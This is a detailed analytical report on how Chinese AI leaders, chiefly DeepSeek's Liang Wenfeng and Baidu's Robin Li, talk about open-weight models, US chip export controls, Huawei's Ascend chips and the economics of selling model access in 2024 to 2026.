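# Chinese AI industry leaders on open source, domestic chips and global reach

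## The speakers, the open-model business and the US chip controls

Chinese companies make many of the world's leading open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. US export controls limit the advanced chips and chip-making tools that suppliers may sell to China. Many of these companies also look for customers abroad, because businesses at home pay little for software. *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) puts the Chinese software market at roughly a quarter the size of the American one. The companies' leaders often speak about openness, chips and foreign markets, and all of them have a commercial interest in what they say.

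Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek releases its models openly and sells access to them at very low prices. Releasing models openly brings it users, reputation and recruits. DeepSeek can also easily blame a shortage of chips for anything it delivers late.

Robin Li runs Baidu, which owns China's best-known search engine, sells cloud computing, designs its own Kunlun chips and builds the Ernie models. Baidu stood to gain from the argument that closed models were better while it kept Ernie closed. After it released weights, it could benefit from cheap models that draw customers to its cloud and applications.

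Kai-Fu Lee once headed Google in China and now leads the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. His company 01.AI began in 2023 as a model developer and soon turned to AI agents for businesses. Companies that build products on top of models benefit when others release good models for free.

Alibaba is an online retailer with a large cloud business, the Qwen family of models and a chip design subsidiary, T-Head. AI and cloud brought in 61.0 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) of Alibaba's 271.5 billion yuan revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Free models can bring paying customers to its data centres. Confident talk about Chinese chips also helps T-Head, which Alibaba plans to list in Hong Kong.

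### What an open release gives away, and what is left to sell

The speakers usually say "open source", although Chinese developers rarely release their models' training data. A closed model, by contrast, is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's product or paid service.

Developers spend very large sums on chips, data and engineers to train a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. An open release publishes that file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, adapt it, or sell access to it in competition with the developer. The developer can't undo the release, but it keeps its data, much of the know-how behind the weights and a head start on the next model.

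The most direct way to earn money from an open model is to sell access through an API, which lets other software use the model on the company's servers. The company bills by the token, a small piece of text. Rival hosts can offer the same weights, so the developer makes a margin only if it runs the model more cheaply than they do or if customers trust it more. Some open models still sell for much more than others. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives these prices per million output tokens in July 2026: 87 cents for DeepSeek V4; $15 for Kimi K3, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI; and $50 for Anthropic's closed Fable 5.

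A cloud company can also make money from a free, open model by renting customers the machines to run it, even when another firm trained the model. This suits Alibaba and Baidu far better than DeepSeek, which has no general cloud business.

Services are a third source of income. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that open models take time and money to set up, and a company can charge for doing that work. Ngai and Leung describe 01.AI's engineers setting up agents at a mining company in Perth, Australia, where one agent schedules rail and port traffic and another reads vendors' emails and writes purchase orders. Finally, a company can put the model into its own application, such as a search engine or a shop, and earn from advertising, commissions or subscriptions.

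Chloe Fang, a founder in AI image and video, told Ngai and Leung that Chinese firms often use open releases "as a global hook" and bring out better closed models later. A leader's praise of open source therefore means most when the company's strongest model is open.

### Training, inference and the cost of leaving Nvidia

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. The chips must exchange results constantly, so a slow link or a faulty chip delays the others. Inference is easy to divide because a small group of chips can answer one user's request while another group, perhaps older or from a different maker, answers the next.

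A shortage of training chips therefore leads to a later or smaller model, while a shortage of inference chips leads to slow service, higher prices or customers turned away. Ganglani reported that executives at Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, made this distinction on an earnings call in November 2026. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, saw no effect on the cloud business from new US rules, because that business mainly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Martin Lau, its president, admitted that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

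Training and inference overlap. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and producing those attempts is inference. Demand for inference also grows with every new user. Here an open release has an advantage that its advocates seldom mention. Once the weights are public, people abroad can run the model on their own Nvidia chips, so the Chinese developer needs no hardware of its own to serve them, though it also earns nothing from them directly.

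Switching from Nvidia to Chinese chips is harder than a comparison of speeds suggests, because most AI software runs on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. The libraries Nvidia has built on CUDA since the 2000s handle the basic arithmetic and the traffic between chips. A team that moves to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, can keep much of its high-level code, but it must replace or rewrite the lower-level routines, which engineers have often tuned by hand for one model of Nvidia chip. It must then find out why the same program runs slower or gives slightly different numbers. In a long training run, these small differences can build up until the run fails. Inference is easier to move because a team adapts a finished model once and then runs it millions of times, which is one reason Chinese chips have gained ground there first.

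### The controls and Beijing's response, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. It would normally refuse those licences. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It limited the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links.

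In October 2023 the bureau closed that gap with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores almost 16,000. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only about 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100. Its low TPP made it weak for training, but it was good for inference, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read weights from memory. In December 2024 BIS revised its controls on advanced computing and chip-making equipment again, adding the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

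BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It did not restrict published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed a licence, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials went on to discourage Chinese firms from buying it.

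The much stronger H200 followed a similar course. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory speed. Its conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on total shipments to China at half of what the maker ships to American customers. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' facilities outside China. Washington also put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

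Beijing then held most of the chips back. Unnamed sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly said that firms could buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference, the same division of labour described above. Scarcity pushed up prices on the unofficial market, where a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China but gave no reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers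 were also taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Chinese companies could also legally rent American computing power. The controls applied to the shipment of chips, so a company in Shanghai could use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. Commerce made a new rule public on 16 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

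Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule requiring sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. An H200 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 chips, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including the control on closed weights.

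The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of Alibaba's earnings call. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was referring to this rule when he said that "new compute export control rules" would affect the next year's products and services. ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) also links Wu's lower forecast for cloud growth to the rule, which was announced on 16 November.

### The July 2026 argument over banning Chinese models

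Washington has also considered restricting Chinese AI models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and in some coding tests it competed with Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, at less than a third of the price. American companies, including the coding start-up Cursor, were already turning to Chinese open models to save money.

The case for restricting Chinese models is known mostly through reporting by the news site Axios, which Quiroz-Gutierrez relays. White House officials reportedly feared that China could use the models for surveillance and that cheap Chinese models could threaten the survival of American AI companies. Under one option short of a ban, US firms using Chinese models would have to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for a breach.

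Huang argued against a ban in an interview with Axios on 21 July. He called the idea of a back door for the Chinese government a "misconception", saying that users can download the models and set their own safeguards. He denied that open models would outcompete American AI and argued that the world needs both open and closed models. He also openly acknowledged Nvidia's interest, since good models from anywhere increase the use of AI and therefore sales of Nvidia computers.

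Huang's argument about surveillance is good for companies that run the weights on their own machines, because their data need never reach China, but it fails for companies that use a Chinese developer's API. Companies that download a model also cannot reliably detect whether training left harmful behaviour in the weights. His argument about competition is weaker, because a price gap of that size threatens companies that depend on selling closed models, even if it benefits their customers and Nvidia.

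### How far to trust each kind of statement

Alibaba and Baidu have shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and a false statement on an earnings call can lead to regulatory action and lawsuits. That makes the call the best source for what a company has already earned or spent. Forecasts deserve less weight because US law protects companies that label them as forecasts, and executives choose what to stress. In coverage of Alibaba's November call, Ganglani reported that the company's 2030 targets remained on track, while Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) led with lower short-term growth and a possible cut to its 2032 data-centre target. Translation adds further uncertainty. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that "our own progress" in domestic computing power was running ahead of expectations, but in Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), what seems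 to be the same remark is about domestic computing power in general.

Speakers face no comparable legal risk in interviews, and an editor can change what they said before it reaches the reader. Interviews are still the best source for a speaker's reasons, because a good interviewer asks for them. Conference speeches are closer to advertising. The audience is usually customers and developers, often joined in China by officials, and the speaker is often launching a product that day. Speeches are mainly useful for establishing when a company adopted a position.

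A leaked record, such as the one from DeepSeek, may show a speaker being more candid than in public, although a founder may also want to impress employees and investors. Nobody vouches for the wording, and whoever leaked it chose what to pass on. Such a record is more reliable for the gist of what someone said than for exact phrases or figures, unless a second source or the company's later conduct supports them.

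## Liang Wenfeng: open models as a mission, computing power as the limit

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public, and most of what outsiders know of his views comes from two texts. The Chinese business publication Waves interviewed him in July 2024, when few people abroad had heard of DeepSeek. Two years later, somebody leaked a record of a long talk he gave to investors in May 2026. Between the interview and the talk, Liang stopped refusing outside money, but his views on open models and chips barely changed.

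### The 2024 interview

DeepSeek set off a price war with its V2 model, released in May 2024. V2 cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, about a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Liang told Waves that he had not meant to start a price war and that DeepSeek had worked out its costs and added a small margin, according to ChinaTalk's English translation, *Deepseek*.

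The interviewer asked what would protect a company that gave its inventions away. Liang answered that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was its team, which builds up know-how that others can't get from a published paper. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work. When Waves pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, he replied, "We will not change to closed source."

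He also said that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money, which is why Nvidia's lead lasts. That weakens his case for open models a little, because a company may earn a great deal from a closed model before rivals catch up.

Liang had no plans to raise capital, because his hedge fund covered the costs. He told Waves that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of that gap to weaker model designs and training methods, and half to less efficient use of data. He also thought that Chinese chip makers struggled because they lacked a technical community and learned of new trends second-hand.

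### The leaked record and its standing

In 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time. It took in more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, according to *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an article by Tencent's news site that Wallstreetcn republished. Liang put in 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion. On 20 May Liang spoke to investors online for nearly four hours. In the record of the conversation, the host asks them not to pass on sensitive details, including the number of chips. A PDF of the whole conversation was circulating in China by late July.

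DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), one of several published versions, carries a warning that software transcribed the speech and AI tidied the result, that the original did not separate the speakers, and that names and numbers may be wrong. Huxiu's editors had not heard the recording. The best support for the text is Li and Wen's report for the newspaper National Business Daily, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (2026). An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine, but DeepSeek did not answer their questions.

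The published versions have small differences that change the meaning. In one, Liang calls open-sourcing a concession DeepSeek makes to others. Huxiu's version has "not open-sourcing" instead, which doesn't make sense. The arguments that follow recur throughout the four hours, so they are unlikely to come from a misheard word.

### Why Liang gives the models away

Liang gave the investors two reasons for openness: DeepSeek's staff came to do something useful for the world, and he could not hold them together without a mission that includes open release. He contrasted this with Zhipu, another Chinese developer, whose openness he thought looked forced.

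His other reason was commercial. An ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year, and giving its product away could destroy most of that. AI might one day account for 10% of the world's economic output, and Liang did not believe any company could keep that much for itself. He argued that a company aiming for 5% would lose to one that offered the same service and settled for 1%, which would lose in turn to one that wanted 0.1%, and so on until a company could not survive on any less. Liang called his policy "restraint" and presented it as a way to make success more likely.

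This argument supports modest prices better than it supports open weights, because a company could keep its model closed and still charge little. Liang justified open weights by the mission and by his belief that closing them would bring no clear benefit. He said that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, and that the company serves its own customers the same model it publishes. If DeepSeek keeps to that, its releases are not just a way to attract customers to a better closed product.

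### Ten months to pay for the hardware

DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a batch of equipment pays for itself in about ten months. Liang considered this a reasonable profit and said it came to roughly six times cost. The ratio fits his advice to count on five years of use from an Nvidia chip, which is six times the ten-month payback period. DeepSeek's figures for its R1 model in February 2025 were similar. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites daily income of $562,027 and a profit of 545% over cost, although DeepSeek calculated the income as if it had billed every token at R1's full price.

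This is far from the "small profit margin" of 2024. During the meeting somebody typed that ten months was too profitable. Liang agreed that he had room to cut the price but saw little point, because everyone could already afford it and a cut would hardly increase use. He also thought that doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's income, so by his own estimate the company gives up a lot of money by not raising it.

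DeepSeek's low price discourages competitors from hosting its models. Liang said that no outside host could make a profit at that price, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had costs several times higher than DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundred times its costs, a host whose costs were twenty times DeepSeek's could still undercut it.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that DeepSeek buys a server for 1 million yuan and earns 100,000 yuan a month from the tokens it produces. It recovers the cost in ten months. A host that needs four times as much hardware per token must spend 4 million yuan to produce the same tokens. At DeepSeek's price it also earns 100,000 yuan a month, so it needs 40 months to recover the cost. The table extends this to other cost ratios, using Liang's estimates that Nvidia chips last five years and Huawei chips at most three. It leaves out electricity,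 staff and interest.

| Host's hardware cost per token, compared with DeepSeek's | Months to recover the cost | Months of profit left on Nvidia chips | Months of profit left on Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 | 50 | 26 |
| 2 times | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| 4 times | 40 | 20 | None |
| 6 times | 60 | None | None |

A host whose costs are four times DeepSeek's could still make a small profit on Nvidia chips late in the chips' life, though electricity and interest might well consume it. A host with twice DeepSeek's costs has a decent business. Liang's claim therefore depends on DeepSeek keeping a large lead in efficiency.

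DeepSeek gives part of that lead away by publishing papers on its methods and, since October 2026, the software it uses to run its models. Liang even told the investors that he would explain to competitors how to reproduce DeepSeek's work if they got stuck. He wasn't worried, because he thought the methods were hard to carry out. He said large companies find it hard to organise the work and small ones lack the people. There is some truth in this. Kai-Fu Lee said on a podcast that Jensen Huang had once visited DeepSeek to put technical questions to its young engineers, who suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026). But a cloud company with thousands of engineers and a strong reason to cut its costs can still learn from published code and narrow DeepSeek's lead.

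Losing some API sales might not trouble Liang much. He described income from businesses and consumers as a by-product of research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever people can. DeepSeek had no sales staff or customer service. Even so, he expected business customers to bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026 and thought a billion a year would cover all the company's costs. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek could support itself on API sales alone.

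### Twenty thousand chips

Liang had now raised a great deal of money, but he still regarded chips as the limit. He raised it partly to keep his staff, who received share options, and he wanted to turn the rest into hardware as fast as possible. He said it would be ideal to spend it all within six months, but he did not expect to manage that. He would consider it an excellent result if DeepSeek's purchasing department spent 20 billion yuan in 2026.

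Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. More were on the way, nearly all from Nvidia. If his figure is right, foreign observers had greatly overestimated DeepSeek's computing power. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cited an analyst's best guess of "upwards of 50k Hopper GPUs", the same family of chips.

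The shortage of computing power limits the size of the models. Liang compared them by active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token, which roughly indicate how much computing it needs. He believed the largest model in the world had about 800 billion and the largest Chinese ones had only tens of billions. American laboratories don't publish such numbers, so the first figure is his guess. He said training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek could not do it even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan. He hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026, or else in 2027.

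Liang's estimates of how far China trails the United States vary within a few sentences of the record. He mentioned 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally summed it up as two years behind with one-twentieth of the computing power. That fraction refers to the computing power China needs to reach a given result, and some of the saving comes from arriving after others have found out what works. Liang acknowledged this when he said that being behind gives DeepSeek more time to find clever methods. He wanted to cut the delay to six or even three months, with more than a twentieth of American computing power. He said that overtaking the United States in everything was unrealistic while the gap in computing power remained so wide.

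### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, while the big internet companies were getting perhaps ten times as many. Liang considered them equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current-generation chips. That was enough to train a model of DeepSeek's present size, but not its next model. He said he was buying the Huawei chips mainly to help Huawei build up its software.

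He added that the internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. It's unclear from the remark which chips he meant, how many, or who would supply them. It's also unclear whether he was referring to American export rules or to Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia. One sentence in an unconfirmed machine transcript isn't enough to show that DeepSeek broke any law.

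Liang predicted that within a year everyone would see that Chinese chips no longer had a software problem. AI can now write much of the code that made CUDA so hard to replace. Engineers can also write the low-level routines in TileLang, a simpler programming language, at a loss of 1% to 2% in speed, which he found acceptable. Liang spoke of TileLang as DeepSeek's own, but ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) credits a team at Peking University. He said that replacing Nvidia's chips would be hard if Chinese companies could buy them normally, but because US controls prevent that, everyone has to make the Chinese ones work.

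Liang also claimed that Huawei's Ascend 950 supernode, in which many chips work as one computer, could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. This is compatible with his statement that one Nvidia chip does the work of four from Huawei, because in the full Chinese text he presents that ratio as what the replacement requires. Huawei matches the Nvidia system by using more chips, two years later and at a cost perhaps 50% to 100% higher. An Nvidia GB200 rack links 72 chips, so Huawei would need about 288. The supernode it exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 has 1,024, according to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found the same trade-off in Huawei's previous generation, where using five times as many chips more than made up for each having a third of the performance.

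According to Yang's figures, the supernode performs one million trillion operations a second at eight bits. That gives each chip a total processing performance of about 7,800, half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The research group Epoch AI also estimates that each chip has about half the performance of an H100. On that basis, the 200,000 Ascend chips that Liang wanted for one very large model would equal 100,000 H100s, five times what DeepSeek had in May.

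Using more chips works only if Huawei can make enough of them. Liang said production was the only remaining obstacle and expected it to last through 2028, though probably not for five years. Epoch AI is more pessimistic and estimates Huawei's output this year at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, with high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Both could be right, since Huawei might eventually make enough chips for DeepSeek and still be far behind Nvidia.

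### After the leak

DeepSeek suspended a second funding round after the remarks spread (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly furious and also delayed plans to list the company. A company would be unlikely to react like that to an invented document, so the pause is some further evidence that the record is broadly genuine.

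By September Liang wanted more from Huawei than he had in May. He told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Training remains the harder task. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model had been refined on Huawei chips. Refinement is a later and smaller stage of training, and the article noted that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training in general.

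Inference has moved faster. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code its live service uses on Ascend chips. With requests averaging 98,000 tokens, V4.1 Flash typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced 138 tokens a second, according to the announcement in TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. DeepSeek took these measurements itself, but on a service with many real users. They bear out Liang's forecast about software, made a little over six months earlier, at least for inference on this model.

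DeepSeek also said that each Ascend card earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. In October it had reported $38 for each GPU, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). The two figures may cover different models and loads, but taken at face value, a Huawei card earns almost half as much as the GPU, much more than a four-to-one ratio would suggest.

The 118 yuan figure seems inconsistent with the ten-month rule. A card earning 118 yuan an hour around the clock would bring in about 850,000 yuan in ten months. An H200 costs about 750,000 yuan even at the inflated prices of China's unofficial market, and Liang's comparison of the two systems implies that an Ascend card costs at most half as much as an Nvidia card. So either the cards are idle for much of the day or DeepSeek now recovers its costs in well under ten months. In the second case, outside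 hosts could make more profit than Liang told his investors.

The release should help those hosts. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted an analyst who said that small teams no longer had to start from scratch on Chinese hardware. The published version covers offline inference, which processes requests in batches, so hosts probably still have to build the part that serves live customers. DeepSeek still gave up some of its advantage, which fits Liang's statement in May that he wanted others to be able to run his models.

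### Cheap AI for the world

Liang expected the world's AI industry to divide its work much as manufacturing has. He told the investors that China would produce the most because it would have the most electricity and eventually perhaps the most chips. Its AI would be about as good as America's and consistently cheaper, like many other Chinese goods. ChinaTalk describes China in this role as the world's "token factory". This can only apply to the 2030s, since Liang expected chips to stay scarce until about 2028. He did not describe any plan for winning foreign customers. DeepSeek's reach abroad comes from downloads and from developers who find its API on their own. When an investor asked whether DeepSeek would build products for fields such as finance and law, as Anthropic does, he said he had not yet thought through its business model in China, according to Momentum Works' translation.

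Liang expected today's agents to be followed by models that keep learning as they work, then models that develop their own successors, and then robots. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up during the four-hour meeting with investors. The investors asked about returns, and the record contains no question from them about safety. But Liang didn't raise the subject either, though he spoke for two and a half hours before the questions began. He described AI that improves itself mainly as a way to save his researchers work.

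## Robin Li and Kai-Fu Lee: two changes of position after DeepSeek

Robin Li spent 2024 arguing against open models. He changed his mind in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines worldwide. Around the same time, Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, gave up its own large models and began to build on DeepSeek's. Li and Lee both said they were responding to what users and customers wanted, whereas Liang gives models away partly out of a sense of mission.

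### Li's 2024 case for closed models

In speeches that year, Li said that closed models were stronger than open ones and would stay ahead. He also said they cost less to run for the same quality. A company can shrink a very large closed model into small ones for particular jobs, and Li claimed that these work better than open models of the same size. A customer could therefore get the same quality from a smaller model, on less hardware.

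He also argued that open models could cost more to run. Customers of a closed model share machines that are nearly always busy, while a company that downloads an open model has to run it on its own machines, which may be idle for much of the day.

ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) quotes Li as calling open-source AI a "wealth trap", probably a loose translation of a phrase he used in July 2024. The phrase is literally "IQ tax" and means money people waste out of ignorance.

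Baidu charged 49.90 yuan a month for its chatbot, Ernie Bot, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*, so Li had a paid product to protect. But Ernie Bot had only 13 million monthly users in January 2025, while DeepSeek had 33.7 million and ByteDance's Doubao had 78.6 million, according to RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025), a Reuters report.

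### The reversal and the Ernie releases

In February 2025 Li said in Dubai that if a company opens its technology, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it". That week Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would be free from April and that it would open-source its next model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. On the 18 February earnings call, Li said DeepSeek had taught Baidu that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", according to *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5* (Li Dan, 2025). He also attributed the decision to confidence in Baidu's technological lead. That is hard to reconcile with his other remarks, since a company that is ahead has the least need to give its model away.

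Baidu released ten variants of Ernie 4.5 on schedule under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. They ranged from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, and the largest used 47 billion of its parameters for each token. One version outscored the base model of DeepSeek's V3 on 22 of 28 benchmarks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But Baidu did not open-source X1, its rival to DeepSeek's R1.

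Baidu apparently kept Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 closed. It launched 5.0 in November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*, and 5.1 in May 2026. In early November 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights, listed collections for Ernie 4.5 and 5.5 but none for 5.0 or 5.1. This evidence is indirect, but Baidu is unlikely to have released the weights of two flagship models without listing them.

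Baidu published the weights of Ernie 5.5 Flash in two steps. On 5 November 2026 it released the base model, which had finished pre-training but could not yet work as a chatbot or agent. Baidu's stated aim, in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), was to spare other developers the cost of pre-training. The finished model, called Preview, was at first available only through Baidu's API, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu released Preview's weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

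| Model | Launch | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | First half of 2025 | Yes, from 30 June 2025, Apache 2.0 |
| Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | None listed |
| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | None listed |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | Yes, under Baidu's own licence |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | Yes, from 24 November 2026, Apache 2.0 |

Baidu therefore published no flagship language model for 16 months after Ernie 4.5. During that time, Li told investors that Ernie 5.1 ranked first among Chinese models on LM Arena's text leaderboard, which is based on users' votes. The lesson he drew from DeepSeek implied that Baidu should open such a model. Developers usually use "Flash" for the smaller, faster version of a model, so whether Baidu opens a larger Ernie 5.5, if one appears, would better show how far Li's position has changed.

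### What became of the 2024 arguments

On the February 2025 call, Li explained his change of position by talking about adoption, and didn't answer any of his earlier arguments about strength and cost.

DeepSeek's open models caught up, which undercut the claim that closed models are stronger. Baidu did not stay ahead by making Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 closed. In August 2026 its management promised to bring Ernie back to the first tier, according to Dolphin Research's *BIDU (Trans)* (2026), a summary of that month's earnings call.

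Li's point about cut-down models was never a good reason for secrecy, because a company can publish the small models too, as Baidu did with Ernie 4.5. His argument about shared machines is his strongest, but it favours hosting any company's model in the cloud, whether or not its weights are public. Baidu's Qianfan platform now makes money this way by selling access to models from its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax alongside Ernie. Qianfan's revenue from outside customers' tokens was more than 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

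Li now says that the real value of AI lies in applications. On the May 2026 call, he predicted that customers would pay for agents that complete tasks, a market he said "should be much larger than tokens" (transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). Baidu's accounts don't yet support this view. In the third quarter, its AI applications earned 2.6 billion yuan, the same as a year before, while AI cloud infrastructure grew 94% to 8.2 billion. ifeng's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) points out that all the growth in Baidu's AI business came from selling computing power.

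There is also little sign of the hoped-for adoption. In the September 2026 ranking of Chinese AI apps that ifeng cites, Doubao led with 419 million monthly users and Baidu's office agent, DuMate, came tenth. Ernie Assistant has done better, with 83% more daily users in June than a year earlier, but Baidu can promote it to the hundreds of millions of people who already use its search app.

### Kunlun chips and a tight supply

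Baidu's executives present its Kunlun chips as a way to cope with chip shortages. In May 2025, after the US government had halted sales of Nvidia's H20, Dou Shen, who runs Baidu's cloud business, told analysts that the company could build strong applications without the most advanced chips. His reason, which Baidu repeats on almost every earnings call, was that it is a full-stack company that owns its chips, cloud, models and applications and can tune each to suit the others.

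On the May 2026 call, Dou said that Chinese AI chips faced "near-term challenges around the capacity and the supply chain maturity", partly because demand was growing faster than supply. He conceded that the chips were still catching up in some frontier training but thought they could compete in inference. Li said that one cluster already linked more than 30,000 Kunlun chips. In August, management again expected supply to stay tight for some time.

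Tight supply raises the price of the computing power Baidu rents out, but it also limits how many chips Baidu can get made. In August, for example, management described the M100, a Kunlun chip designed for inference, as already launched, but in the November results it said only that the chip should be ready for mass production by the end of 2026. Baidu is also preparing to list the chip business separately, which gives its executives a reason to stress demand.

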